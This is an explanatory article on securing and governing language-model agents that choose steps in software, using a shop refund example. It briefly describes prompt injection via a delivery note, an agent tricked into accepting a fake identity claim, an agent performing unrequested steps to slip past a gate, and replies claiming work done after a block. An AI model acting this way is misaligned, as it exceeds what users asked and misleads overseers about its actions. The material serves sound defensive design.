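# Governance and security of language models that choose actions within software control flow

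## What does it mean to put a language model in a program's control flow?

Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including which branches it takes, which steps it repeats and when it stops. In most software, a programmer decides all of this before the program starts. For example, a loop over eight items runs eight times, and an "if" branch runs only when its condition holds. In model-directed control flow, the code passes text to a large language model (LLM), a program trained to produce text in reply to text, and the reply determines which step runs next. Developers have built a growing number of systems that work this way over the past four years.

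Most of these steps are requests to other programs, for example to look up a record, move money, or send a message. Those programs usually belong to an architecture that is older than this use of language models and has its own ways of coordinating programs and its own security controls.

### Microservices and fixed orchestration

A microservice is a small, separately deployed program that does one job and that other programs call over a network. An online shop might have separate services for orders, payments and email, each with its own team and release schedule. *Building Secure Microservices-based Applications Using Service-Mesh Architecture* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual reasons for this design: a team can change one service without disturbing the rest, and can run extra copies of whichever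 service is busy. The drawback is that the design creates many network connections between programs whose copies start and stop all the time, with no network perimeter inside which everything can be trusted.

Orchestration means calling services in the right order, and ordinary code usually does it. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) defines orchestration as deterministic when the same inputs, configuration and system state produce the same sequence of calls on every run.

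Take a shop that refunds an order if the customer asks within thirty days of delivery. The customer types an order number into a form, and this code runs:

```
order = orders.look_up(order_number)
if order.days_since_delivery <= 30 and not order.refunded:
    payments.refund(order_number, order.amount_paid)
    email.send(order.customer, "Your refund is on its way.")
else:
    email.send(order.customer, "We cannot refund this order.")
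```

The program looks up the order, checks the rule, pays or refuses, and sends the email. A real version would have more branches, such as for a mistyped order number or a payments service that doesn't respond, but a programmer would have written those in advance too. Anyone who can read the code can list every path through it. Requests on day 29 and day 31 take different branches, but the orchestration is still deterministic because the date is part of the system state.

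Engineers have settled on a common set of controls around services like these. The definitions here follow Chandramouli and Butcher, and the definition of the gateway follows their *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025).

- Service identity: a unique name, usually carried in a digital certificate, that every running copy of a service presents.
- Mutual TLS: an encrypted connection on which each side proves its identity to the other.
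- Authorization rules: statements of which callers may make which requests to which services.
- Gateway: an entry point that matches each incoming request to the right service and applies policy to it on the way.
- Rate limit: a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given time.
- Circuit breaker: a switch that cuts off requests to a copy of a service once its failures pass a threshold, and restores them when it recovers.
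- Distributed tracing: a linked record of all the calls that one request sets off across different services.

Engineers often install most of these in a service mesh, a layer of small proxy programs that sit beside the services and handle their traffic. Chandramouli and Butcher note that fine-grained authorization may still have to happen inside the service, because only the service's own code contains the business logic. For example, a mesh rule can establish that the refund process may call the payments service, but a single "if" statement in the code above determines whether order 4417 qualifies for a refund.

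### Tool calls and the agent loop

Fixed code handles unforeseen requests badly. *What are agents?*, a documentation page from the AI company Hugging Face, gives the example of a surfing-trip customer who has forgotten a passport, may arrive two days late, and asks about a Tuesday lesson with cancellation insurance. A program is unlikely to have a branch for that request. The shop has the same problem when a customer writes that one of two kettles arrived cracked, the promised replacement never came, and they want a refund for the broken one, because the refund code has no branch for half an order.

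A language model can make something of such a message, but it can only produce text. Everything else comes from the software around it, as Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. The link between the two is the tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. For the cracked kettle it might look like this:

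```
{ "id": "call_3",
  "name": "refund_payment",
  "input": { "order_number": "4417", "amount": 30.00 } }
```

According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, a tool call's name identifies the function, its input must fit a format set by the developer, and its id lets the application match the result to the request later. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the matching code. It then sends the result back to the model, along with everything earlier in the exchange, and receives a reply.

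A tool call is just text until ordinary code acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, and the model determines when and how to call them. Weber points out that the surrounding software also holds the passwords and keys for the services. So code can always intervene between the request and its effect.

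One tool call does not make an agent. An agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model for the next action, carries it out and returns the result to the model. For the shop, the core of it could be this short:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + customer's message
repeat up to 20 times:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains no tool call:
        stop, and show output to the customer
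    result = run(output)
    history = history + output + result
```

Nothing in these lines refers to an order, a payment or thirty days. The tool descriptions list the possible actions, the refund rule is now a sentence in the instructions, and the sequence of calls is determined only when the program runs. The limit of twenty is the only control flow the programmer has kept. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes such limits as a common way to maintain control, since without one the loop ends only when the model's output ends it.

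Given the kettle message as input, the model might first output a call to the orders service for the customer's recent orders. The result shows order 4417, for two kettles at $30 each, delivered 41 days ago. The second output is a call to the same service to check whether a replacement shipped, and none did. The instructions allow refunds within thirty days and don't mention broken promises, so the third output could be either the $30 refund call shown above or a polite refusal. Suppose it is the refund. The code runs it, the fourth output is a call to the email service, and the fifth contains no tool call, which ends the run. The full sequence of outputs, calls and results is the run's trajectory. Lwin and Kumar observe that under this kind of orchestration identical inputs may give different sequences on different runs, partly because the software picks each output by sampling from a range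 of likely ones.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, trace the loop to ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which a model alternates between working out what to do and calling a tool. They describe it as the standard way to build an agent, but argue that a program should handle looping, branching and sequencing, and a model should do only the parts that need judgment. Similar loops are older than language models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which calls the software that runs the loop a "harness", notes that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also have them. Whereas a chess engine takes in only chess positions, the shop's agent takes in whatever a customer writes. That can include a prompt injection, which is text that causes a model to follow someone else's instructions.

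Standards bodies have only begun to work on how far all this departs from ordinary distributed software. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe an agentic architecture as one that takes in instructions, uses them to gather further context, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response, with repeated exchanges between agent and model along the way. In February 2026 they asked the public, among other questions, how such architectures differ from microservices.

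### From fixed workflow to open loop

Most systems that use a language model fall somewhere between six lines of fixed code and a fully open loop. The usual terms for them come from *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang published on Anthropic's website in December 2024. It calls the whole family "agentic systems" and divides it into workflows, in which code written in advance sets the path that models and tools follow, and agents, in which the model works out during the run how to proceed and which tools to use. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the clarity in a note also headed *Building effective agents*. He had complained that most people who said "agent" assumed everyone else shared their definition.

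Two categories are somewhat coarse for securing or auditing such a system. Hugging Face uses a continuous scale that measures how much of the program's flow depends on the model's output. The refund process can sit at several points on that scale.

At the fixed end, the model only fills in text. The code looks up the order, applies the thirty-day rule and pays or refuses as before, and the model writes the email. A bad output can embarrass the shop or mislead the customer, but it cannot cause a payment. This remains true when the program makes several model calls in a row, as long as code fixes their order. Schluntz and Zhang call that pattern prompt chaining and suggest programmed checks between the steps.

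At the next level of control, the model picks a branch. It reads the customer's message and returns a label such as "refund", "exchange" or "technical problem", and the code runs the matching procedure. Schluntz and Zhang call this routing and give customer service as an example. This is already model-directed control flow because the model's output determines what runs next, though a programmer wrote every procedure it can select and could test each one. Qi and colleagues favour a version in which the program prompts the model to choose the next stage at certain points and branches on the answer, while the list of stages stays in the code.

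A model can also write a plan. For the kettles it might produce four steps (find the order, check for a replacement, refund $30, send an email), which ordinary code then carries out. The sequence is new each time, but it is complete before the first call, so a person or a program can review it. That review is less useful if the model can revise the plan as results come in, as in the design Weber calls planner-executor. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a recent, related design in which a program that the model starts makes the tool calls. It advises developers to confine such a program to a bounded stage, with a list of eligible tools, a stopping condition and a maximum number of retries.

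In an open loop, the model chooses every step, including when to stop. Weber's survey of 22 systems puts coding agents in this category. They show the user only the final result and make an open-ended number of model calls per task, whereas the number of calls in a workflow depends on its design.

Sources disagree about where workflows end and agents begin. Schluntz and Zhang count a system as a workflow when a central model breaks a task into subtasks and hands them to other models, even though nobody defines the subtasks in advance. Weber reports that some authors class the same arrangement as autonomous, because a model determines how many calls take place. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates it from both predefined workflows and autonomous agents. Weber's own definition of "agent" covers any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, which would include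 the model that only writes the shop's emails. One design can also contain another. The shop might sensibly route plain refund requests to the fixed code and send only the unusual ones, like the cracked kettle, to an open loop. A product's label is therefore weak evidence of who controls the sequence of steps, and it is safer to look at what the model's output can change.

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined how people build these systems in practice, using 6,003 public templates from n8n, a platform on which users create automations by connecting blocks on a screen. The study traced whether a model's output could reach an external action, such as sending an email or adding a database entry, and what stood in between.

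| What stands between the model's output and an external action | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| Code that branches, parses or checks | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 26.52% |
| No path to an external action found | 22.71% |
| A human approval step | 2.78% |
| Untraceable by the method | 6.20% |

The 26.52% probably understates the share of templates with an unguarded path, because Tang and colleagues gave each template one label, and a single path with a check or an approval moved the whole template out of the "nothing" row. These rows also don't correspond to positions on the range. If a model writes an email and the next block sends it, the template counts as direct action, although the model didn't choose any part of the sequence. A separate classification by main task matches the range more closely. In that classification, 31.12% of the templates mainly generated text, and 16.64% mainly did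 planning or multi-step agentic work. Open-ended designs are therefore a sizeable minority in this collection, but public templates include many tutorials and demonstrations, so companies' private systems may look different.

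## What changes when the model, not the code, picks the next step?

Replacing the shop's refund code with an agent changes three things. Two identical requests can lead to different sequences of calls. The number of possible sequences becomes too large for anyone to list them all. And text that the program takes in as data, such as a customer's message or a delivery note, can change what the program does next. The term "non-deterministic", which people often apply to language models to cover all three changes, describes only the first. Engineers could eliminate that one and the other two would remain.

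### The same request can take different paths

The shop's fixed refund code is deterministic, meaning that the current state s and the input x determine the next state s′. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) writes this as s′ = f(s, x). *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures how far agents depart from this by running six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model.

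Yagubyan ran each task ten times and scored how often the runs agreed on the sequence of tools and on the arguments, with 1 meaning that all ten agreed. Tool sequences averaged 0.87 and arguments 0.69. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences, depending on the model. For deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the scores fell to 0.79 for tool sequences and 0.52 for arguments. When runs differed, 60% of the first differences occurred in the first two steps. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well score differently.

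Many of these differences are harmless. One run for the cracked kettle might check for a replacement before looking up the order and another might check afterwards, but both might end with a $30 refund and an email. Mandl and colleagues call two results process-equivalent when they agree on every property that later steps use. In Yagubyan's tests, variation in arguments had no significant link to success, apparently because much of it was just different wording. But when the ten runs used similar tool sequences, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied more.

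Differences in arguments matter more when the argument is a sum of money or a medical order. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, found groups of runs with the same setup in which the orders differed but the pass-or-fail verdict did not. With a Llama model, 26 groups contained some runs that placed an order and some that didn't. In 61 of the 72 runs without an order, the agent declared itself finished.

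Small uncertainties also build up over a long run. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of LLM-driven penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), gives an upper limit of κ^L on the chance that two runs agree on every decision, where L is the number of sampled decisions and κ is the highest chance that any one of them comes out the same twice. If a model picks one tool 90% of the time and another 10% of the time at every step, two runs match at a given step with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They match for six steps about 30% of the time, and for twenty steps about 2% of the time. Yagubyan's agents repeated themselves more often than that, presumably because most of their tool choices were close to certain.

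### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. Tool calls are also made of tokens, so one unusual draw can make the system refuse a refund it would otherwise have issued.

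Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but runs still differ. Anthropic tells developers who relied on this setting that it "never guaranteed identical outputs", and Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, half of them at temperature zero. One agent at that setting attempted the same 500 tasks ten times and solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them each time. The spread was no smaller than at the usual temperatures. The clinical study, however, found that orders differed more as temperature rose, so a low setting can reduce variation in some systems.

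The variation that remains at temperature zero comes largely from arithmetic. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, the rounding can determine which one the model picks. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies changes in batch size as the main cause. It rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

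The company's researchers tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They received 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. On an ordinary service, then, the number of other people using the same server can affect whether the shop's agent refunds a kettle.

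Behavior also changes more slowly, from one model version to the next. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that at higher effort settings Fable 5.2 started extra agents to review its own coding work, on tasks where Fable 5.1 had not. Anthropic also says that Claude Opus 4.7 tends to call tools less often than Opus 4.6. A developer who changes only the model's name may therefore get a different sequence of calls from the same instructions.

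A model update can also remove a means of control. Developers could force Fable 5 to call a named tool next. Fable 5.1 returns an error for such a request, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* advises naming the tool in the instructions instead. A developer who needs to guarantee a step now has to run it from ordinary code.

### Too many sequences to list

A workflow with three yes-or-no branches has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. Now give a model five tools and let it make up to six calls, in any order and with repeats. There are 5 possible sequences of one call, 25 of two calls, 125 of three, and so on:

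5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,530

Five tools give about 119 trillion sequences with the limit of twenty in the shop's loop. These figures count only tool names. A refund on a $60 order can be any of 6,000 amounts in whole cents, and an email can contain any text.

The comparison is a little unfair to agents, because fixed programs can also have enormous numbers of paths. A loop over eight items with one branch inside it has 2⁸ = 256. But a programmer wrote that branch's condition, so a tester can examine it once and rely on it in all 256 cases. The agent loop has no written condition that separates runs ending in payment from runs ending in refusal.

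The 19,530 sequences are also not equally likely. Most are pointless, such as six emails in a row, and Yagubyan's models used only a handful per task. Someone estimating the usual quality of service can reasonably concentrate on that handful, but anyone protecting the payments service has to consider every sequence the software permits, because an attacker will look for the rare ones.

### When data redirects the program

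Data also affects what fixed code does. If an order was delivered 31 days ago, the refund program takes its refusal branch. But the programmer chose which data could have that effect and what each value would do, and nothing a customer types into the order-number field can make the program issue a payment that the rule forbids.

In an agent loop, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's message and every tool result reach the model as one body of text, and the next action depends on all of it. This makes prompt injection possible. For example, if a courier's delivery note contains a sentence addressed to the model, the orders service returns the note as part of an ordinary result, and the sentence may change the next tool call. Whoever wrote the sentence doesn't need a password or have to break into anything, because the shop's own agent makes the call with the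 shop's keys.

Older software had a related weakness. Some programs built database commands by pasting in text from users, and could run commands hidden in that text. Engineers dealt with this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. The same fix doesn't work for a language model, because the model has to interpret the customer's text to decide what to do about it. Labelling a passage as untrusted makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it, but the model may still follow them.

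AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists prompt injection among the threats to an agent's inputs, which include documents, sensor data and messages from other agents. It says security frameworks built for microservices can largely cover an agent's inputs and actions, but the reasoning in between needs special measures. That is too optimistic for prompt injection. Mutual TLS can establish that the delivery note came from the orders service and that nobody altered it on the way, but the note can still contain the injected sentence.

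Data can redirect an agent even when there is no attacker. In the opinion paper *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, Pathak describes a composite case based on patterns in real deployments. An agent was checking a company's software for vulnerable packages when a network fault garbled the answer to one of its queries. The agent couldn't check the answer and treated it as valid, so it filed tickets for vulnerabilities that didn't exist and missed real ones.

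Suppose the shop pays for fully repeatable inference, so that the same text always leads to the same next call. Engineers could reproduce failures more easily, but almost every customer message is new. A customer who writes "chipped" instead of "cracked" may set off a different sequence of calls, and nobody can tell which one without running the agent. Delivery notes could still redirect the agent, and an injected sentence that worked once would work every time the same text came up. Repeatability would also be incomplete because, as Mandl and colleagues point out, tool results and other information change between runs.

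### Is it a category error?

Qi and colleagues argue in *LLM-as-Code*, published in June 2026, that no improvement in models will make them suitable for running a program's control flow. Loops and branches must run exactly as specified, and programming languages guarantee that for any input. Understanding a message, summarising a document or judging a case, by contrast, has no single correct output. A language model samples all its outputs from a probability distribution, including those that determine what happens next. Qi and colleagues therefore call it a "category error" to give a model work that must be exact.

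Qi and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. Three lines of code can run the loop. A model in charge of it may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or stop too soon. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but the chance of at least one grows with the number of decisions. This task involves about 17: eight fetches, eight summaries and a report. If each decision is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, 84% of runs contain no mistake. At 99.9%, the figure is 98%. Only 100% accuracy would match the coded loop. They argue that the usual remedies don't close the gap, because better prompts only improve the odds and each retry is another sampled decision. Output forced into a valid format can still be the wrong step.

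The calculation supports a weaker claim than a category error, because error rates are a matter of degree. If a model made one mistake in a million decisions, few teams would care whether a model or a loop fetched the pages. The calculation also treats every mistake as final. An agent that notices the fifth page is missing can go back for it, and one that fetches the first page twice can still write a correct report.

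The loop's advantage is that it is a written rule, so a reader can establish in advance that the program will fetch all eight pages. Removing the randomness of sampling would not give a model this advantage, because a perfectly repeatable model could still leave out the fifth page, and would then do so on every run. This argument holds even as models improve, at least until someone can derive a model's behaviour from its internals with the same confidence.

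Qi and colleagues also tested their code-driven agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps in the three task groups it targets. For the same groups, the public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. Different teams built the two systems, so control flow may account for only part of the gap.

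Another difficulty for the argument is that a system can be governed even when nobody can predict the requests it will receive. Fixed code has always served unpredictable people. Visitors to the shop's website search, fill a basket, empty it, press the back button and open a second window, in sequences that no programmer listed. Engineers handle this by checking each request as it arrives, so the site refuses payment for an empty basket whatever came before. Code can check an agent's tool calls in the same way.

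The comparison is weaker for permissions, because a visitor can act only on their own orders, while the shop's agent may be able to reach everyone's. An employee who can issue refunds is a closer match, since employees also make judgments about other people's money and can be misled by a fraudulent email. But an employee handles perhaps a few dozen cases a day, whereas one misleading text can affect every copy of an agent that reads it.

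For some tasks, a programmer also can't write the steps in advance. A person investigating why a customer's payments keep failing might check the card, then the billing address, then a log from the payments service, using each result to decide where to look next. A programmer couldn't fix that order without already knowing the answer. Qi and colleagues concede this for exploratory work with no known structure. For a job such as searching code for security flaws, they propose a loop in which the model chooses each step while the program enforces the step limit and checks whether to stop. The shop's agent already has a similar loop. Their case is much stronger where the structure is known. A thirty-day rule fits in one line of code, so there is little reason to have a model apply it.

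### What a reviewer can no longer read from the code

A reviewer of the fixed refund program can draw its call graph, a map of which parts of the program can call which others. From the map and the code, the reviewer can establish that the program issues a payment only after it has looked up the order and checked the date. The agent's call graph is one point with a line to every tool, and it doesn't show the sequence in which the agent will call them.

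Existing software for running multi-step jobs depends on that map. Pathak notes that Airflow, a widely used workflow engine, needs the whole graph of tasks before a job starts. If an agent runs as one task inside Airflow and fails, the engine reports the failure but can't locate the step that caused it. Temporal, another engine, handles changing sequences better, but debugging by replay assumes that the same actions give the same results. That assumption fails when step six depends on what a model produced at step five, unless engineers take extra measures, such as storing the model's output. Pathak concludes that static verification, which means checking code without running it, doesn't apply to agents. That goes slightly too far, since an analyst can still verify the code of each tool and the limit of twenty calls, though not the sequence of steps the model will choose.

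Decisions also become hard to trace to a line of code. When the fixed program refuses a refund on day 31, the cause is `order.days_since_delivery <= 30`, and changing the number changes every later decision in a known way. When the agent refunds a kettle on day 41, the cause might be the wording of the instructions, the customer's tone, an earlier tool result, the model version or the load on the server. An engineer can add a sentence forbidding late refunds, but needs many more runs to find out how often it works and whether it has disrupted anything else.

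Permissions are easy to derive from the fixed program. It needs to read orders, issue refunds and send email, and a reviewer can refuse it anything else. The agent's list of tools also sets an outer limit, but nobody knows before a run which tools a request will need. The simplest approach is to make all of them available for every request, so a customer who asks only about a delivery date is talking to a program that can issue refunds. If one of the tools runs arbitrary database queries or operating-system commands, even the outer limit restricts little, because that one tool allows thousands of different actions.

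## How much of the sequence should be handed back to code?

Moving some decisions from the model back into ordinary code can restore much of what the reviewer has lost. The main designs differ in which decisions they move, but all give up some of the flexibility that made a model attractive. A few recent experiments show roughly how much is lost.

### Typed proposals

The smallest change is to treat each tool call as a proposal that code checks before it runs. The developer declares a type and a permitted range for every field, and the code checks the call against them. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) applies this to laboratory instruments. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A server checks each field against the instrument's physical limits and, if a call fails, returns an error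 naming the field and the limit it broke.

This barely reduces flexibility, because the model still chooses every step, but it also guarantees little. A schema for the shop's refund tool could reject a negative amount or a malformed order number, but it would accept a well-formed request to refund $30 on the wrong customer's order. The instrument paper calls its property "bounded execution" rather than safety.

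*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a small pilot that gave one model the same tools with free-form documentation, with formal schemas, or with schemas plus structured error messages. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not badly chosen ones. The model completed no task under any condition, so the pilot can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work. Typed fields also don't show where a value came from. CaMeL addresses that separate problem by labeling data by its origin.

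### State machines

A well-formed request can still rest on an unverified identity. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a test of a refund agent at the software company Salesforce. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay.

Salesforce's remedy was a form of state machine, a list of the stages a process can be in and the moves allowed from each. The refund process now starts in an identity stage and leaves it only when a verification function returns success. Within a stage, a model can still interpret what the customer writes and word the reply. Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate. Deciding whether the customer is verified should involve none, but a friendly request for an order number can be left almost entirely to the model.

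Mui gives no figures for the new design. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured a similar design. In their test, a simulated user gives the agent a purchasing plan. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps without asking for a repeat. Code records each step as to do, blocked, done or cancelled, and marks a step as done only when it has a receipt. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every due step the right number of times and does nothing else.

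The experiment varied how strongly this record influenced the agent. In the weakest version, the agent had only the conversation so far. The next added an accurate checklist to every turn. Another replaced the checklist with a direct instruction, such as "already done". The strongest added a gate that refused any action the record ruled out. The table gives the share of successful episodes for ten-step plans. Each figure is based on 128 episodes. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out its thinking before each turn.

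| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction each turn | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Instruction and gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Showing the model an accurate record helped much less than telling it what the record implied, and with the gate, the small model did as well as the large one. But the score with the gate is a poor measure of either model, because the researchers calculated that a program that tried to carry out every request would score 0.99 behind the same gate. For the larger model, the gate's advantage over instructions also loses statistical significance under a second scoring rule, which doesn't penalise a refusal for quoting an order code.

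The gate's weak point is how it interprets requests. A separate model call matched each message to a step in the plan, and it was almost always right when the messages followed standard wordings. When another model reworded them, matching accuracy fell to about 98% and success behind the gate fell from 1.00 to 0.78, since one misread message in 44 turns can spoil an episode. With the smaller model, the reply after 70 of 86 refused actions read as if the work were done. In the shop, a customer could be told that a refund is on its way when the gate has blocked it. Telling the agent about the refusal within the same turn removed the problem.

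A gate can also let through a series of permitted steps that nobody requested. In a version of the test with working tools, when the user asked for a blocked step, the smaller model carried out the earlier steps itself, which unblocked the requested step. The gate admitted each call because it was allowed when the model made it. A stricter gate, which also refused any step the user hadn't asked for, raised success from 0.88 to 0.96.

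Zhang and colleagues then tried the approach on two outside benchmarks. On simulated airline customer service, a gate built from the airline's policy raised the larger model's success from 0.39 to 0.54. It did not help the smaller model, which rarely attempted forbidden changes. On PM-Bench, where the hard part is noticing a cue in free text, a gate that enforced its own reading of the cues lowered the smaller model's score from 0.63 to 0.55. It refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. A gate is therefore well suited to checking facts in a record, such as whether the shop has already refunded an order, but poorly suited to interpreting text, such as deciding whether a customer's description of a kettle amounts to damage.

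### Procedures that the model writes once

A more drastic design uses the model as a programmer. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines this design by three conditions. First, the model runs once, to write the procedure. Second, ordinary code then does all the orchestration, and it sets the trigger and output format for any remaining model calls, which are limited to narrow subtasks. Third, each procedure must pass checks for security flaws, valid syntax, successful execution and accurate output before it is used.

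For the shop, the result might look like this:

```
claim = extract(customer_message)        # the only model call
order = orders.look_up(claim.order_number)

if order.customer != signed_in_customer or order.refunded:
    staff.review(claim)
elif claim.damaged_items > order.items_bought:
    staff.review(claim)
elif order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    payments.refund(order.number, claim.damaged_items * order.unit_price)
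    email.send(order.customer, "Your refund is on its way.")
elif claim.promised_replacement and not order.replacement_shipped:
    staff.review(claim)
else:
    email.send(order.customer, "We cannot refund this order.")
```

The model reads the message about the cracked kettle and fills in three fields: order 4417, one damaged item, and a promised replacement. The code makes the rest of the decision. On day 41 it sends the case to a member of staff, as it would every time it received those fields. A prompt injection can still corrupt the fields, but the worst result is a refund on the customer's own order within thirty days. A reviewer can confirm all of this by reading the code, as with the original refund program.

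The compiled version required the shop to decide in advance what a broken promise is worth. In the open loop, the shop had no rule for this, and the model's output settled each case. The compiled version also handles only the complaints someone anticipated. A customer whose parcel went to a neighbour who has since moved away gets the standard refusal on day 31 unless the shop adds a branch for that case.

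Trooskens and colleagues tested the approach on 400 function-calling tasks, in which a program must pick the right function and its arguments. It completed 384. The other 16 failed the checks before deployment, so none would have produced wrong results in use. Writing a procedure took 9,600 tokens, while having a model handle a request directly took 552 tokens each time. The procedure therefore saves tokens after about 17 requests (9,600 / 552), as long as they all fit the same procedure.

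In the second test, on 5,680 invoices, procedures with no model calls extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, because suppliers lay out their invoices in so many ways. Procedures that called a model reached 80.0%, the same as a model working directly. Most business processes probably resemble the invoices more than the function calls, so a compiled procedure will usually include a model call.

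A compiled procedure can be reviewed, but someone still has to do the review, and the checks before deployment are imperfect. The security check caught 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs. The generated code was also harder to follow than human code, averaging 23.8 rather than 8 on a standard complexity measure that counts independent paths.

A procedure can also pass its tests in a way its designer didn't intend. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote workflows for eight reasoning tasks, using tools that people had designed. With one method, the generated workflows averaged 0.67, against 0.55 for handwritten ones. The whole gain came from two tasks, where the generated code didn't use the tools and solved the problems by pattern matching and search. On the other six tasks, the generated workflows averaged 0.57, slightly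 below the 0.59 of the handwritten ones. Most of these shortcuts also worked on new examples, but some ran to hundreds of steps, which makes them hard to read and so removes one reason for choosing fixed code.

### Letting the path vary and checking the result

Mandl and colleagues, who proposed the idea of process-equivalent results, leave the model free to take any path between two fixed points. Before the run, the developer writes down which properties of the result matter and what conditions they must meet. The model then works in what Mandl and colleagues call a controlled variation space, where everything it produces counts as a draft. At the end, an exit check G compares the result y with the conditions C:

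G accepts y if and only if π(y) satisfies C

Here π(y) denotes only the properties of the result that matter. The model can't change C during the run, so it can't lower the standard its work is checked against.

Their example is a coding agent that must make a payment service reject invalid bank account numbers. Its work must meet seven exit conditions, including that all existing tests pass, that the agent adds no unapproved software library, and that the acceptance tests are unchanged. One run writes the check directly and passes, and another passes with quite different code. A third uses an unapproved library and fails, even if its code works. The exit check can protect only the properties that somebody listed. The conditions don't mention lower-case account numbers, so one accepted version might allow them and another might not.

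It also works only while drafts can stay drafts. An agent can rewrite code in an isolated copy many times, but it can't take back an email. Any step that is hard to undo therefore needs its check before it happens, which limits how much of the sequence can vary. Mandl and colleagues combine this with how easily someone can check the result:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Wide freedom, automatic acceptance | Acceptance with samples or later review |
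| Irreversible | Narrow freedom, strict check before the effect | Human approval, or no model at run time |

The shop's agent could look up orders and compare dates in any order, since neither changes anything. A refund within thirty days is hard to reverse but easy to check. Refunding the kettle on day 41 is hard both to reverse and to check, which is a reason to send it to a person.

The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has measured whether placing the boundaries this way improves results. Mandl and colleagues summarise the closest evidence, a study by Dhage of agents in regulated tasks. In that study, state machines, forced tool choices and output checks had mixed effects on whether repeated runs matched. Most setups became fully repeatable only when code also checked the agent's plan against a schema before the first tool call.

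### Who proposes and who executes

Researchers who put language models in charge of computing infrastructure have mostly settled on a similar division of labour. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of orchestrating services that run partly in data centres and partly on machines near the user (the "edge-cloud continuum"). Typical decisions are where to run a workload or how to repair a failed service.

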